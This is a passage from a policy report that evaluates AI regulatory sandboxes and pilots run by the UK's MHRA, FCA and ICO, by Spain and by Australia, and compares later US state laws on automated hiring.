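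The developer of DeepX AI, a tool for assessing possible skin cancers, asked whether an advance plan could let clinicians confirm fewer of the tool's results at each stage. Even if the software did not change, its mistakes would then be more likely to reach patients. The MHRA therefore recommends judging a change by its effect on the tool's clinical role as well as by how much of the software it alters.

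### Changes that matter to patients

Manufacturers need to know which changes in performance they should act on. A statistically significant change is one that chance alone would rarely produce. In all three areas of phase 2, the MHRA found that a statistically significant change may not be clinically important, and vice versa.

A statistically significant increase in errors can be unimportant to patients, and an important one can fail to reach significance, largely because significance depends on the number of cases. If minor formatting mistakes rise from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent between two batches of 100,000 summaries, the increase is statistically significant but hardly matters to patients. If wrong drug doses rise from one to three between two batches of 100, the increase is not statistically significant, but the hospital should investigate immediately.

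Eye2Gene, which analyses eye scans for inherited diseases, was one example. A new scanner may change the images enough for software to detect a difference without making the diagnoses any less accurate. It is harder to catch a fall in accuracy that comes without a detectable change in the images. Genetic tests, the usual standard for checking which gene is responsible, are inconclusive in more than 40 per cent of inherited eye disease cases, so the developer often has no reliable answer to check the tool against.

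Eye2Gene also shows how difficult it is to choose a limit. In a case study published by the MHRA, the developer reports that the tool identifies inherited eye disease with 93 per cent accuracy, and proposes allowing updates under an advance plan if accuracy stays between 70 and 98 per cent. Among 1,000 patients, wrong results could rise from 70 to 300 and still be within the limits. The workshop participants found the plan underdeveloped, particularly on how the developer would decide on changes.

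A manufacturer that monitors only average performance can miss other problems. In a workshop scenario, the cancer-detection tool Octopath found about 91 per cent of the relevant cases, just above its 90 per cent threshold, but its results varied noticeably from week to week. DeepX's developer was concerned that good overall results could hide worse performance on darker skin, which is scarce in British data.

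This evidence is stronger than the evidence on human checking, because a single clear example is enough to show that statistical and clinical importance can differ. It is not enough to determine where a manufacturer should set a threshold, which depends on the disease, the alternatives and the consequences of an error. Phase 2 produced no general method for weighing these factors.

### What participants thought of the trial

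The MHRA made 31 recommendations for itself, manufacturers, approved bodies and others. The main ones were for guidance on advance change plans, clearer advice on when software counts as a medical device, worked examples of how to measure AI diagnostics, and better oversight of healthcare products that fall outside device law. The trials provide good support for clearer guidance, because participants repeatedly could not tell what the current rules required. They are less useful for deciding what that guidance should contain, since the main thresholds remain undecided.

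MHRA hired the research agency Woodnewton to evaluate phase 2. Woodnewton interviewed participants and others involved, observed some activities, and surveyed a wider group by questionnaire. It also drew on programme documents, patients' perspectives and the experience of MHRA's own team. Using an outside agency made the evaluation more independent than is usual for a sandbox.

According to MHRA's summary, satisfaction was high. People praised the management of the programme and the chance for developers, regulators and clinicians to talk openly. They also had practical complaints:

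- The six months of participation were too short, and technical experts thought that testing alone needed six to 12 months.
- The paperwork was burdensome, and the terminology was unclear.
- Some workshops were too theoretical or dominated by people who knew the regulations best.

The most consistent complaint was that the findings had not yet become guidance or policy. One participant said the Airlock's "real value" would come only when they did. The sandbox had already been running for two years, and companies outside it still had to work from rules it had shown to be unclear. MHRA states that the sandbox's reports are not formal guidance, so they do not solve this problem.

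Woodnewton evaluated how the programme worked and how people experienced it. It did not measure whether the products harmed fewer patients, made fewer mistakes or reached hospitals sooner, and the trials were not designed to provide that data. Like Singapore's pilot, phase 2 tested a process, not its impact. High satisfaction is a good reason to keep the format, but developers may value access to a regulator whether or not it makes their products safer.

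The Department of Health and Social Care is giving a third phase £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029, according to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). One stated aim of the phase is to turn the findings into guidance. MHRA's *AI Airlock*, the programme's web page, gives the launch date as 6 October 2026 and invites applications on how to monitor devices after they go on sale. The longer funding could let the agency follow clinicians long enough to find out whether they do check less.

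## UK trials in finance and data protection

The MHRA kept the AI products in its trials apart from patient care. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) went further with AI Live Testing, in which banks and other firms try out AI on real customers. The FCA proposed the scheme in April 2025 and began work with the first firms that October.

### From invented data to real customers

The FCA has a separate scheme for early experiments, the Supercharged Sandbox, which gives firms computing power, technical support and synthetic data. A lender can use it to test a credit model without risk to real customers, but synthetic data can't show how customers would react, such as by misreading a chatbot's answer or disputing a refusal. Live Testing is for firms that have finished experimenting. Towers (2026), an FCA head of department, writes in *AI Live Testing* that the regulator wants to help firms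 past "POC paralysis", in which proofs of concept never reach the market.

Under the FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, issued for the second round of applications in January 2026, a firm must have:

- a working proof of concept that it plans to launch within a few months;
- a list of the risks specific to its AI, and some testing already done;
- a way to test the system live against those risks;
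- evidence that principles of AI governance influenced the design.

The FCA's *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025) had asked for "effective" testing before a firm applied. The later wording is looser, which may help small firms join, but it makes safeguards during the trial more important because customers are already using the product. The FCA may also reject uses outside financial services, including human resources, so a bank probably could not enter the kind of hiring software that New York regulates in the trial.

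### What the FCA and Advai examine

The FCA's technical partner is Advai, a London company that specialises in testing AI systems. Advai receives everything that firms send to the FCA, and its staff work on FCA laptops under confidentiality agreements.

Each firm first discusses its system's purpose, technical design, oversight and possible failures with the FCA and Advai. They then assess whether the firm's planned tests and monitoring address those risks. Finally, the firm runs and monitors the system in the live market, and all three evaluate the findings. Because the firm does the testing itself, Advai can criticise a badly designed test but depends on the firm for the results. Singapore's pilot required an outside company to do the testing.

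Like Singapore's organisers, the FCA looks at more than the AI model. Towers explains that it also considers the context, human oversight and controls on inputs and outputs.

The FCA's proposal gives the example of a lender that uses AI to decide who gets credit. The lender might compare approval rates, interest rates and loan terms across demographic groups and regions. To limit the harm from mistakes, it could cap the number of loans during the trial, have staff review decisions and agree in advance how to stop the system.

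One suggested measure is the default rate in economic upturns and downturns. Each group of firms tests for only about six months, which is too short to cover both, and many bad loans take longer to go wrong. The lender could fill the gap with historical data, as the FCA suggests, but that data cannot show whether borrowers rejected by the previous system would have repaid. A live trial like this can reveal unequal approval rates fairly quickly, but it provides much weaker evidence of whether the lending was sound.

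### The two cohorts

The FCA chose seven firms for the first cohort. It later added eight places, one of which went to Scottish Widows, a pensions and insurance company from the first cohort (FCA, 2026).

| | First cohort, from October 2025 | Second cohort, from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, Scottish Widows, UBS |
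| Uses include | Debt resolution, financial advice, complaints handling, customer engagement, help with spending and saving | Support for investment decisions, credit score insights, payments by AI agents, detecting money laundering, checking customers' identities |

The FCA chose a mix of large and small firms whose new uses of AI could benefit consumers and markets. The participants, like those in the Airlock, are therefore not typical of firms that use AI.

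### Objections and suggestions

The FCA received 67 responses to its proposal, only 15 of them from firms it regulates. The rest came from consultancies, technology companies, universities, trade associations and others, some of which sell AI or ways of testing it. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports that respondents welcomed the idea but raised many problems.

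Many of the questions were about how good a system has to be. Respondents asked whether 90 per cent accuracy was enough or a firm needed 95, and whether AI should match human staff or clearly outperform them. A single accuracy figure is not enough to set that standard. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, software that approves every payment is 99.9 per cent accurate and catches no fraud. A few respondents doubted that firms could adequately validate the most capable models.

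Firms also worried about AI they buy from others. A supplier may refuse to disclose a model's error rates or known biases, or update the model without telling the bank, which still has to answer to the regulator. New York's auditors had similar trouble getting data from vendors. A few respondents added that senior managers, who can be personally accountable under FCA rules, hesitate to approve AI because they do not know which "reasonable steps" would protect them.

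Respondents suggested that the FCA:

- publish performance benchmarks for similar uses of AI, and anonymised case studies;
- test how systems cope with hostile inputs and market crises;
- track who gets accepted, refused or flagged, and not only whether the model has changed;
- collect reports of AI incidents;
- consider links with schemes abroad, such as Singapore's AI Verify.

The FCA gave few direct answers. It said its summary did not set out its own views, promised to consider the suggestions and went ahead with the scheme. It had already ruled out new AI-specific regulations in favour of existing rules, so firms that wanted certainty had to rely on any guidance that followed.

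### Protection from enforcement

A few firms wanted a "safe harbour" that would give firms some regulatory protection in return for sharing their findings, including failures. Respondents also wanted the FCA to keep the trials separate from its supervision of firms.

The January 2026 terms contain neither promise. The FCA decides case by case whether to give a firm individual guidance on how a rule applies to it, or to waive or modify a requirement. It does not audit or certify the systems, and it can end a firm's participation at any time. A bank that finds its chatbot has misled customers must therefore consider that the regulator it shares the evidence with can punish it.

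The FCA has good reason not to offer general immunity, because the trials involve real customers and a firm that could not be punished would have less reason to stop a harmful test. The proposed safe harbour was narrower. The FCA could take prompt disclosure into account when setting a penalty and still require the firm to compensate its customers. That would encourage firms to be open about failures, which the regulator needs if it is to learn from them.

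### What the trials have produced so far

Nobody can yet judge the outcomes, because the FCA has not published its evaluation. It first planned to publish in spring 2026, then at the end of that year. The FCA's *FS25/5* (2025), the web page for the feedback, now gives the first quarter of 2027. The January terms attribute an earlier extension to live testing, which can take months.

The measures in the original proposal include the number of firms that applied and tested successfully, the types of model, their uses, any measurable effect on the market and evidence of good outcomes for consumers. Most of these describe activity rather than whether customers were better off, which a firm could test by randomly sending half of its complaints to the AI system and half to staff. The FCA will also evaluate its own scheme, which Ranchordás identified as a weakness of sandboxes generally.

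On 19 October, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), the report on good and poor practice it had promised for that year. The report uses examples from Live Testing, the Supercharged Sandbox, and the FCA's supervision and contacts with industry. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) describes it as help with applying existing rules to AI. In the trade press, O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026) highlighted the risk of depending too much on suppliers, while Prickett's *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI* (2026) emphasised consumer outcomes and resilience.

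Respondents had raised the same concern about suppliers with the FCA a year earlier, before any firm had begun testing, so the trials were not needed to discover it. The second cohort was still testing when the report came out. In November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for AI agents in financial services. Firms in the second cohort were testing payments by such agents, but that does not show that the trial shaped the guidance.

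### Yoti and the Information Commissioner

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) runs a sandbox in which organisations get free advice on data protection law. According to the ICO's *Early exit strategy*, they can currently stay for up to 12 months. At the end the ICO writes a report on the work and, where appropriate, a "statement of regulatory comfort".

Yoti, a British company whose AI estimates a person's age from an image of their face, joined the sandbox in November 2020. It wanted the software to work on children aged 6 to 12, so that websites for children could keep adults out. The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2022) discusses whether Yoti's face images were "special category" data, which includes biometric data when an organisation uses it "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone. If they were, Yoti would have to meet additional conditions under data protection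 law.

Yoti argued that it estimated ages without identifying anyone. But the ICO had told organisations in its own guidance that they needed to meet the conditions whenever they used biometrics to learn something about a person, make a decision about them or treat them differently, and a website that turns away an adult does all three.

The ICO sided with Yoti, concluding that the company was not processing special category data. It distinguished age estimation from facial recognition, which compares a face with others to establish identity. It did not decide whether the images counted as biometric data, because the answer would make little practical difference to Yoti's duties.

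The ICO advised Yoti to assess the risks of using children's data, make its privacy and consent notices easier for children to understand, and record why the special category rules did not apply. Yoti revised its data protection impact assessment, a document that sets out the risks of using personal data, and used the ICO's advice to develop its notices.

The ICO then changed its guidance for everyone. It still treats most such uses of biometrics as likely to involve special category data, but it allows an organisation to show that its use does not identify anyone. Although the guidance is not binding, the change counts as very strong evidence of influence under the test used for the other schemes, because the ICO named Yoti's case as the reason and published the old and new wording.

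The case is much weaker evidence about the product. The ICO relied on Yoti's account of how the software worked, which was reasonable for a question about the software's purpose. The ICO also repeated Yoti's claim that the estimates were accurate to within 1.28 years, but reported no test of its own. Yoti had planned a trial on an esports platform, but the pandemic prevented its partners from taking part.

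### Advice before a police trial

A later case looked more closely at how a model works. West Yorkshire Police wanted software to predict whether a domestic abuse incident would lead to another within a year, and how serious the next one would be. The developers had trained the model on about 250,000 past incidents, using more than 140 pieces of information about each.

The force had removed postcodes because they can stand in for characteristics such as race. According to the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2025), the regulator advised the force to find other stand-ins by checking which variables correlate closely with protected characteristics. The ICO also wanted officers to make their own assessment before seeing the software's prediction. This is a simple precaution against the over-reliance that worried participants in the Airlock, though an officer can still change a sound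 judgement after seeing the score.

The force reduced the number of factors in the model, but the sandbox could not show whether the advice made its predictions fairer. The ICO was originally going to receive updates from a trial in which the software ran in the background. The force replaced this with a live trial in Leeds, and the ICO's work ended in July 2025, while the force was preparing for it.

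### How well the ICO's sandbox works

The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Insights Report 2024* reviews 14 projects. Participants gave the ICO's team an average of 9.1 out of 10 for the application stage and 9.7 for planning. Eight participants completed a survey at the end, and all agreed that they understood the law better and felt more confident about complying with it. Two estimated that they had saved between £100,000 and £499,999 on costs such as legal advice, and another two estimated savings of between £20,000 and £49,999.

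Like the Airlock's evaluation, these figures measure participants' experience, not whether the public was better protected. The highest scores date from before most of the work, and the savings are participants' own estimates. Most of the 14 projects concerned data sharing or digital identity, so the scores are little evidence about AI in particular.

Good advice from the sandbox does not guarantee that a product will survive, either. The Cancer Awareness Trust used the sandbox to develop a generative AI health service, but the trust had gone into liquidation by the time the ICO published its *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2026) on the project. The ICO has since obtained government funding to improve the sandbox and study its economic impact, according to Wired-Gov's *ICO publishes update to government on economic growth commitments*. The sandbox is still taking AI projects, including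 a new one on AI for children recorded in the ICO's *Latest news* in February 2026.

### One question for four regulators

A company may need advice from more than one regulator. A health forum that uses AI, for example, may have to follow data protection, online safety and consumer law. The FCA and the ICO therefore joined Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the Competition and Markets Authority in a one-year pilot called the AI and Digital Hub. The four already worked together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Preparing for launch* (2024) promised companies tailored answers through a single point of access, paid for by the government.

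The hub opened in April 2024. It accepted questions about new AI or digital products that offered a public benefit and concerned at least two of the regulators. Its advice was informal and non-binding, so a company could not rely on it as a ruling.

Few companies used the hub. Whittaker's *Cross-regulatory innovation support for AI* reports that it received 30 applications in the year, answered nine in full and gave partial help to 11. The regulators published eight anonymised case studies so that others could use the advice, but only four mention AI in their titles. The other four cover subjects such as age checks and financial advertising.

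The DRCF published its own evaluation of the pilot in October 2025. Companies reported that they understood the rules better, felt more confident, and saved time and money. One said the advice had sped up its investment process. The regulators thought the pilot had improved their cooperation. These reports are reasonable evidence that joint advice can help a company, but the pilot had too few users to show that many companies want it. Low demand could mean that few products raise problems for several regulators at once, or that few companies had heard of the hub.

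The regulators opened a Thematic Innovation Hub on the day they published the evaluation, rather than simply extending the pilot. The new hub covers one subject at a time, starting with AI agents. Companies with similar products are likely to ask similar questions, so each answer may help more of them than answers from the original hub did.

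## Trials held before a rule took effect in Spain and Australia

In its trial, Spain helped companies practise meeting the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems before those requirements applied. Australia's federal government tested a draft assessment form before it required agencies to use one. The Australian form could still change when its trial began, but the EU had already adopted the AI Act when Spain chose companies for its trial.

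### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act dates from June 2024 and has four risk tiers, which ISMS Forum's *Guía para comprender mejor el nuevo Reglamento de Inteligencia Artificial RIA* lists as follows:

- **Unacceptable risk:** The Act bans these uses. A new ban from December 2026 covers systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.
- **High risk:** Companies may sell and use these systems if they meet detailed duties.
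- **Limited risk:** The main duties concern transparency, such as marking AI-generated images.
- **Minimal risk:** The Act imposes almost no specific duties.

High-risk systems include those used in listed fields such as employment, public benefits and policing, and AI in products already covered by safety rules, such as medical devices. The provider must manage risks, check its data, keep technical records and logs, make human oversight possible, and ensure the system is accurate and secure. It must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against these requirements. The deployer has fewer duties, including assigning competent people to oversee the system and reporting serious incidents.

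A system's risk tier depends on its purpose. In an example from *Guía práctica y ejemplos para entender el Reglamento de IA* (2025), by Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, cameras that recognise employees' faces to record their working hours are high-risk, but a system that checks a face only to let an employee into the building is not.

### Spain's rehearsal

The Spanish government set the rules for its sandbox by royal decree in November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. It accepted applications from 23 December 2024 to 23 January 2025 (Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service, 2024). By then the Act was final, so the trial could affect guidance and later amendments but not the original duties.

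The government selected 12 high-risk systems from 41 proposals, according to AESIA's guide, or 44, according to the ministry's closing announcement, Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The systems came from essential services, biometrics, employment, critical infrastructure, machinery and healthcare products. Work began in April 2025, and in June the government appointed 40 independent experts to support the participants.

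The companies received training on the Act, compared their systems with its requirements and adapted the systems accordingly. They also went through simulated conformity assessments. According to AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025), these covered risk records, data traceability, human oversight and technical performance, including error rates and demographic bias. For software that recommends staff for promotion, a simulated assessment might check whether the company can trace its training data, whether a manager can overrule a recommendation, and whether the software makes more mistakes about women than men.

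Spain published 16 guides in December 2025: two introductions, 13 guides to technical requirements and a checklist. AESIA presents them as the result of the sandbox, but according to its practical guide, earlier versions existed before the project began. The participants used these drafts and helped develop them. The practical guide doesn't list the changes, so readers cannot tell which advice came from the companies' experience and which the government had already written.

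The guides are not binding. They are meant to help companies until harmonised standards, the EU-wide technical specifications for meeting the Act's requirements, are ready. AESIA expects a European Commission working group to use them as a basis for European guides.

The sandbox was partly meant to assess the real impact of the Act's duties. For that, the government would need to report what compliance cost, which requirements the companies failed at first and what the simulations uncovered. The ministry's closing announcement of 12 June 2026 contains no such figures and mentions no evaluation report. It says that 11 systems finished but does not explain what happened to the twelfth.

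AESIA's practical guide reports that the guides were helping participants prepare for compliance and improve their internal quality and security systems. This is the organisers' own judgement, and the guide gives no survey results to support it. The participants also had experts to consult, so a small company with only the guides may find them much harder to follow.

The ministry says Spain's AI bill, which the government approved on 26 May 2026, reflects the sandbox initiative. The bill would let other supervisory authorities set up sandboxes in their own sectors and would require the relevant fundamental rights authorities to take part. The statement shows that the government wanted to continue using sandboxes, but it does not link these clauses to any finding from the trial.

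### Why the EU postponed the duties

Less than three weeks after the sandbox closed, the Council of the EU gave final approval to the digital omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* dates that approval to 29 June 2026. The EU published the amendments on 24 July as Regulation 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). They came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives the new dates:

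| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Each member state must have a national AI sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The companies in Spain's sandbox therefore practiced complying with duties that will not apply until about 18 months after the sandbox closed, or longer for AI in products. The omnibus also allows the Commission's AI Office to run an EU-level sandbox that gives priority to smaller companies, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

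Late standards explain the delay better than anything learned in Spain does. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the Commission's proposal tied the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, common specifications or guidelines. Stand-alone systems would have had to comply six months after the Commission confirmed that these were available, and AI in products after 12 months. The proposal set the new dates in the table as the latest possible dates, and the final law made them fixed.

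The timing also makes Spanish influence on the delay less likely. When Spain published its guides in December 2025, it promised to update them once the EU approved the omnibus, so the Commission had already proposed the delay. The Commission worked with Spain on the sandbox, and its officials may have heard informally that companies were struggling without standards. But neither the ministry nor AESIA claims that the sandbox contributed to the delay.

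Industry pressure may have affected the dates. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) lists reducing the regulatory burden and addressing implementation problems among the omnibus's aims. Companies would welcome both, but the stated aims do not show how much influence their lobbying had.

### Australia's draft form

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which oversees digital policy for the federal government, ran its trial from September to November 2024. In its *Pilot Australian Government artificial intelligence (AI) assurance framework*, the DTA told the 21 volunteer agencies that the evidence would inform its recommendations on future requirements. This approach comes closer to Jowell's strict definition of a pilot than New York's law or Canada's directive does.

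The draft "framework" was really a form with 11 sections. In the first three, an official described the planned use of AI and its benefits, and rated nine risks as low, medium or high. The risks included unfair discrimination, privacy problems and damage to public confidence in the government. Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment* sets out how to combine the likelihood of a harm with its consequences:

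| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Likely | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Possible | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Rare | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

If every risk was low, a senior official could approve the use and end the assessment. If even one risk was rated medium, the agency had to complete the other eight sections, change the project until every risk was low, or drop it. The later sections covered subjects such as fairness, privacy and ways to challenge a decision, and ended with a lawyer's sign-off and a review by an internal governance body.

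### What the agencies found hard

Australian agencies reported 43 assessments, according to *Context, data and rationale*, part of the Digital Transformation Agency's pilot report. Twenty-two stopped after the first three sections, and 14 went further. The agencies did not specify the type of the other seven. Only two of the 43 uses were rated high-risk. None of the 14 longer assessments was finished by the end of the trial, and none had received the lawyer's sign-off.

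Rating the risks caused the most difficulty, and 43 per cent of survey responses named it as a challenge. The draft told officials to rate each risk after taking account of safeguards, so they had to judge both the danger and how well the safeguards would work. In the Digital Transformation Agency's (DTA) *Findings and recommendations*, participants said that officials "don't know what they don't know", and those with less experience tended to underrate or overlook risks. The DTA acknowledges that agencies may have rated some uses as low-risk because they didn't recognise the dangers, which casts doubt on the trial's own figures.

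Legal review was the other main obstacle. Lawyers wanted to know exactly what they were approving and usually needed at least several weeks to give advice. Some agencies would have had to hire outside lawyers. The trial lasted only three months, and agencies had more urgent work than a voluntary exercise.

Despite these problems, many participants found the form useful. Sixteen agencies returned 23 surveys, and in about two-thirds of them, respondents said the form had revealed risks that existing procedures would have missed. Most assessments took five working days or less to write up, though one took over 20 days and involved more than 20 officials.

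In 41 per cent of the survey responses (about nine), participants said the assessment had led them to change their AI project. Canada's published reviews report no such changes. The Australian figure is some evidence that a questionnaire can affect a system's design, though it is based on a few volunteers' own accounts and DTA does not describe what they changed.

The report recommended making assessments compulsory with some flexibility for agencies, clarifying the risk questions, revising the legal review, and simplifying other parts of the form after further consultation.

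### From the draft to the requirement

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency released the report on 17 November 2025 and published the final form on 1 December, along with a new *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025). The policy took effect on 15 December and binds most federal departments and agencies. They must begin assessing new uses of AI by 15 December 2026 and apply the policy to existing uses by 30 April 2027.

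The two texts are similar enough to compare individual clauses:

| Subject | Draft of 2024 | Response from the trial | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Agencies wanted clear requirements, but some already had their own procedures | Compulsory for covered uses, though an agency may build the form into its own procedure |
| Decisions covered | AI that materially influences "decision-making" | This could cover most government activity | AI that materially influences "administrative decisions" |
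| Risk ratings | After safeguards | Too subjective | Before new safeguards |
| Legal review | A lawyer must state whether the use is lawful | Nobody completed it | The agency records whether it sought advice |
| Reassessment | At each new stage of the project or after significant changes | Not always practical | After material changes, and a review at least yearly for high-risk uses |

The change to the risk ratings is the clearest case of a pilot finding shaping a rule. Participants criticised a specific instruction, and the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) proposed replacing it and did so in the final form. DTA also says in the form's introduction that the pilot findings "shaped this version". The report came out only two weeks before the form, so DTA had probably drafted much of the form by then. But its interviews with participants had ended in January 2025, so it could have used what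 they said while drafting.

Suppose an agency wants to use AI to draft replies to pension claimants. An official thinks a minor privacy breach is possible, which the draft form's matrix rates as a medium risk. If she takes into account a planned check by staff, she may decide a breach is unlikely, which makes the risk low and ends the assessment. Under the final form, she must ignore the planned check at this stage, so the risk stays medium and the agency must complete the full assessment.

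The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) tells officials to choose the higher rating when they are unsure, whereas Canada tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know. In the Australian tool, the highest rating for any one risk becomes the overall rating, so low risks elsewhere cannot offset a serious one.

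Officials will probably still disagree about the ratings. The guidance defines a "moderate" consequence for discrimination partly as "moderate levels of discrimination leading to noticeable harm", which is circular. DTA had considered a checklist of features that would automatically raise a rating above low, but the guidance does not include one. Such a checklist would help inexperienced officials much more than circular definitions.

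The effect on coverage is less clear. The new wording about administrative decisions addresses the participants' complaint, and the Digital Transformation Agency also dropped a clause that covered any project costing more than $10 million. But the final criteria, in an appendix to the policy, add AI designed to use personal, sensitive or security-classified data, which could bring many routine systems back into scope. The pilot report does not propose this addition, so it probably came from elsewhere.

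Weakening the legal review removes a source of delay but also a safeguard. The guidance still says agencies should get legal advice before using AI to automate an administrative decision under an Act. For other uses, an agency can go ahead without a lawyer's approval, even if the risk is high. The trial showed that the review was slow, but nobody completed one, so there is no evidence from the trial of how many unlawful uses a review would catch.

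Some requirements rest on very little evidence from the trial. No agency completed a full assessment, so DTA made full assessments compulsory for medium- and high-risk uses without knowing how long they would take. The trial was also too short to test reassessment. Some agencies objected to assessing dozens of existing systems, but DTA decided that exempting these systems would undermine public trust and gave agencies more time instead.

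The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) had also hoped to learn whether high-risk uses needed central oversight, but two cases were too few to provide strong evidence. Its *AI use case impact assessment*, the part of the policy that contains the new duties, nevertheless requires agencies to report high-risk uses to DTA once they decide to deploy them. The Australian Government's AI plan for the public service also lists an AI Review Committee, starting in December 2025. Central reporting is a sensible precaution and should give DTA more cases than the trial did.

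## What later North American laws took from New York and Canada

New York City's audit requirement has not spread to the states. Colorado, California, Illinois, Connecticut and New Jersey have all adopted measures on automated hiring since 2024, but none of them requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit or publish impact ratios. Canada's federal government tried to regulate AI in private companies as well as in its own departments, but its bill lapsed in January 2025.

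### The state measures in December 2026

| Measure and date | Who is covered | Independent audit? | Results published? | Does it make a discriminatory result unlawful? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 (enforced since July 2023) | Employers and employment agencies | Yes, yearly | Yes | No | City consumer and worker protection department |
| California, civil rights regulations (since October 2025) | Employers and their agents, who may include vendors | No | No | Yes, unless the employer can justify it | Civil Rights Department, courts |
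| New Jersey, disparate impact rules (since 15 December 2025) | Employers, including for tools they buy | No | No | Yes, unless the employer can justify it | Division on Civil Rights, courts |
| Illinois, amended Human Rights Act (since 1 January 2026) | Employers | No | No | Yes | Department of Human Rights, courts |
| Connecticut, Senate Bill 5 (in stages from October 2026) | Employers and developers | No | No | No, but AI is no defence under existing law | Attorney general |
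| California, privacy regulations on automated decisions (from 1 January 2027) | Larger businesses | No | No | No | Privacy agency, attorney general |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) | Employers and developers | No | No | No | Attorney general |

Where the answer in the fifth column is no, ordinary discrimination law still applies, as it does in New York.

Colorado's 2024 law would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Users would also have had to complete impact assessments. *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) reports that legislators then spent two years and three sessions trying to amend it. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that they had postponed its start to 30 June 2026, and that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April. On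 14 May, the governor signed a law that replaces the duty to prevent discrimination and the impact assessments with notices, explanations, corrections and human review. The 2024 law never took effect, so Colorado has no evidence of how its assessments would have worked.

The replacement law could still be delayed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) cites a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI as a possible cause. The attorney general's office was still holding a hearing on draft rules on 26 October, about two months before the start date. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for another twelve months. The office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations"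 at first, which would not bind it later. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations wanted stronger rules. New York's enforcement agency also finished its guidance only days before enforcement began.

### How much the software has to count

New York's law generally applies only if a tool's output counts for more than any other factor. Colorado's threshold is much lower. The output must affect the outcome and be a "non-de minimis" factor, meaning more than trivial (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The bank in the earlier example gave its CV-scoring software 30 per cent of the total mark and its recruiter 40 per cent, which probably kept it outside New York's law. In Colorado it would almost certainly have duties, because the software's score could decide whether an applicant got an interview. An employer could not avoid those duties by moving a few percentage points from the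 software to the recruiter.

The dispute over the threshold has continued in the rulemaking. The attorney general's office asked for views on a low and a high version of the "non-de minimis" test, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). Crenshaw objects that the interim draft goes beyond the statute by presuming material influence in some cases.

California's privacy regulations are narrower than New York's law. They apply only if a business uses software's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves every recommendation without reading the file would not meet this test. The hospital in the earlier example, which gave its software 50 per cent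 of the mark, would avoid California's regulations if a recruiter properly reviewed each result, but New York's law would still apply.

This exemption is better than New York's because the employer has to give a person real work to do, not just change a weight on paper. Outsiders will still struggle to tell whether that person does the work, so null compliance could easily recur.

California also requires covered businesses to let people opt out or appeal to a human reviewer. An employer doesn't have to offer either option if it uses the tool solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job and the tool works without unlawful discrimination. An employer that relies on this exception has a reason to test its software, but it doesn't have to hire an outside auditor.

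### Making the result unlawful

Local Law 144 requires an audit but sets no pass mark. Illinois, New Jersey and California's civil rights regulations don't require an audit but can impose liability for the outcome. Illinois also forbids employers to use ZIP codes as a stand-in for race or other protected characteristics, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

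Suppose a retailer's software selects far fewer women than men. Under New Jersey's rules, an applicant must first show that the software has a disproportionately negative effect on women. The retailer must then show that it needs the software to achieve a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest. If the retailer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

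The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) contains the agency's replies to public comments on these steps. The first draft required the alternative to be "equally effective". The agency removed those words after the American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey and the state bar association objected, so an alternative can now qualify even if it costs the employer somewhat more. The retailer could not defend its software simply by showing that recruiters would take longer to read the applications.

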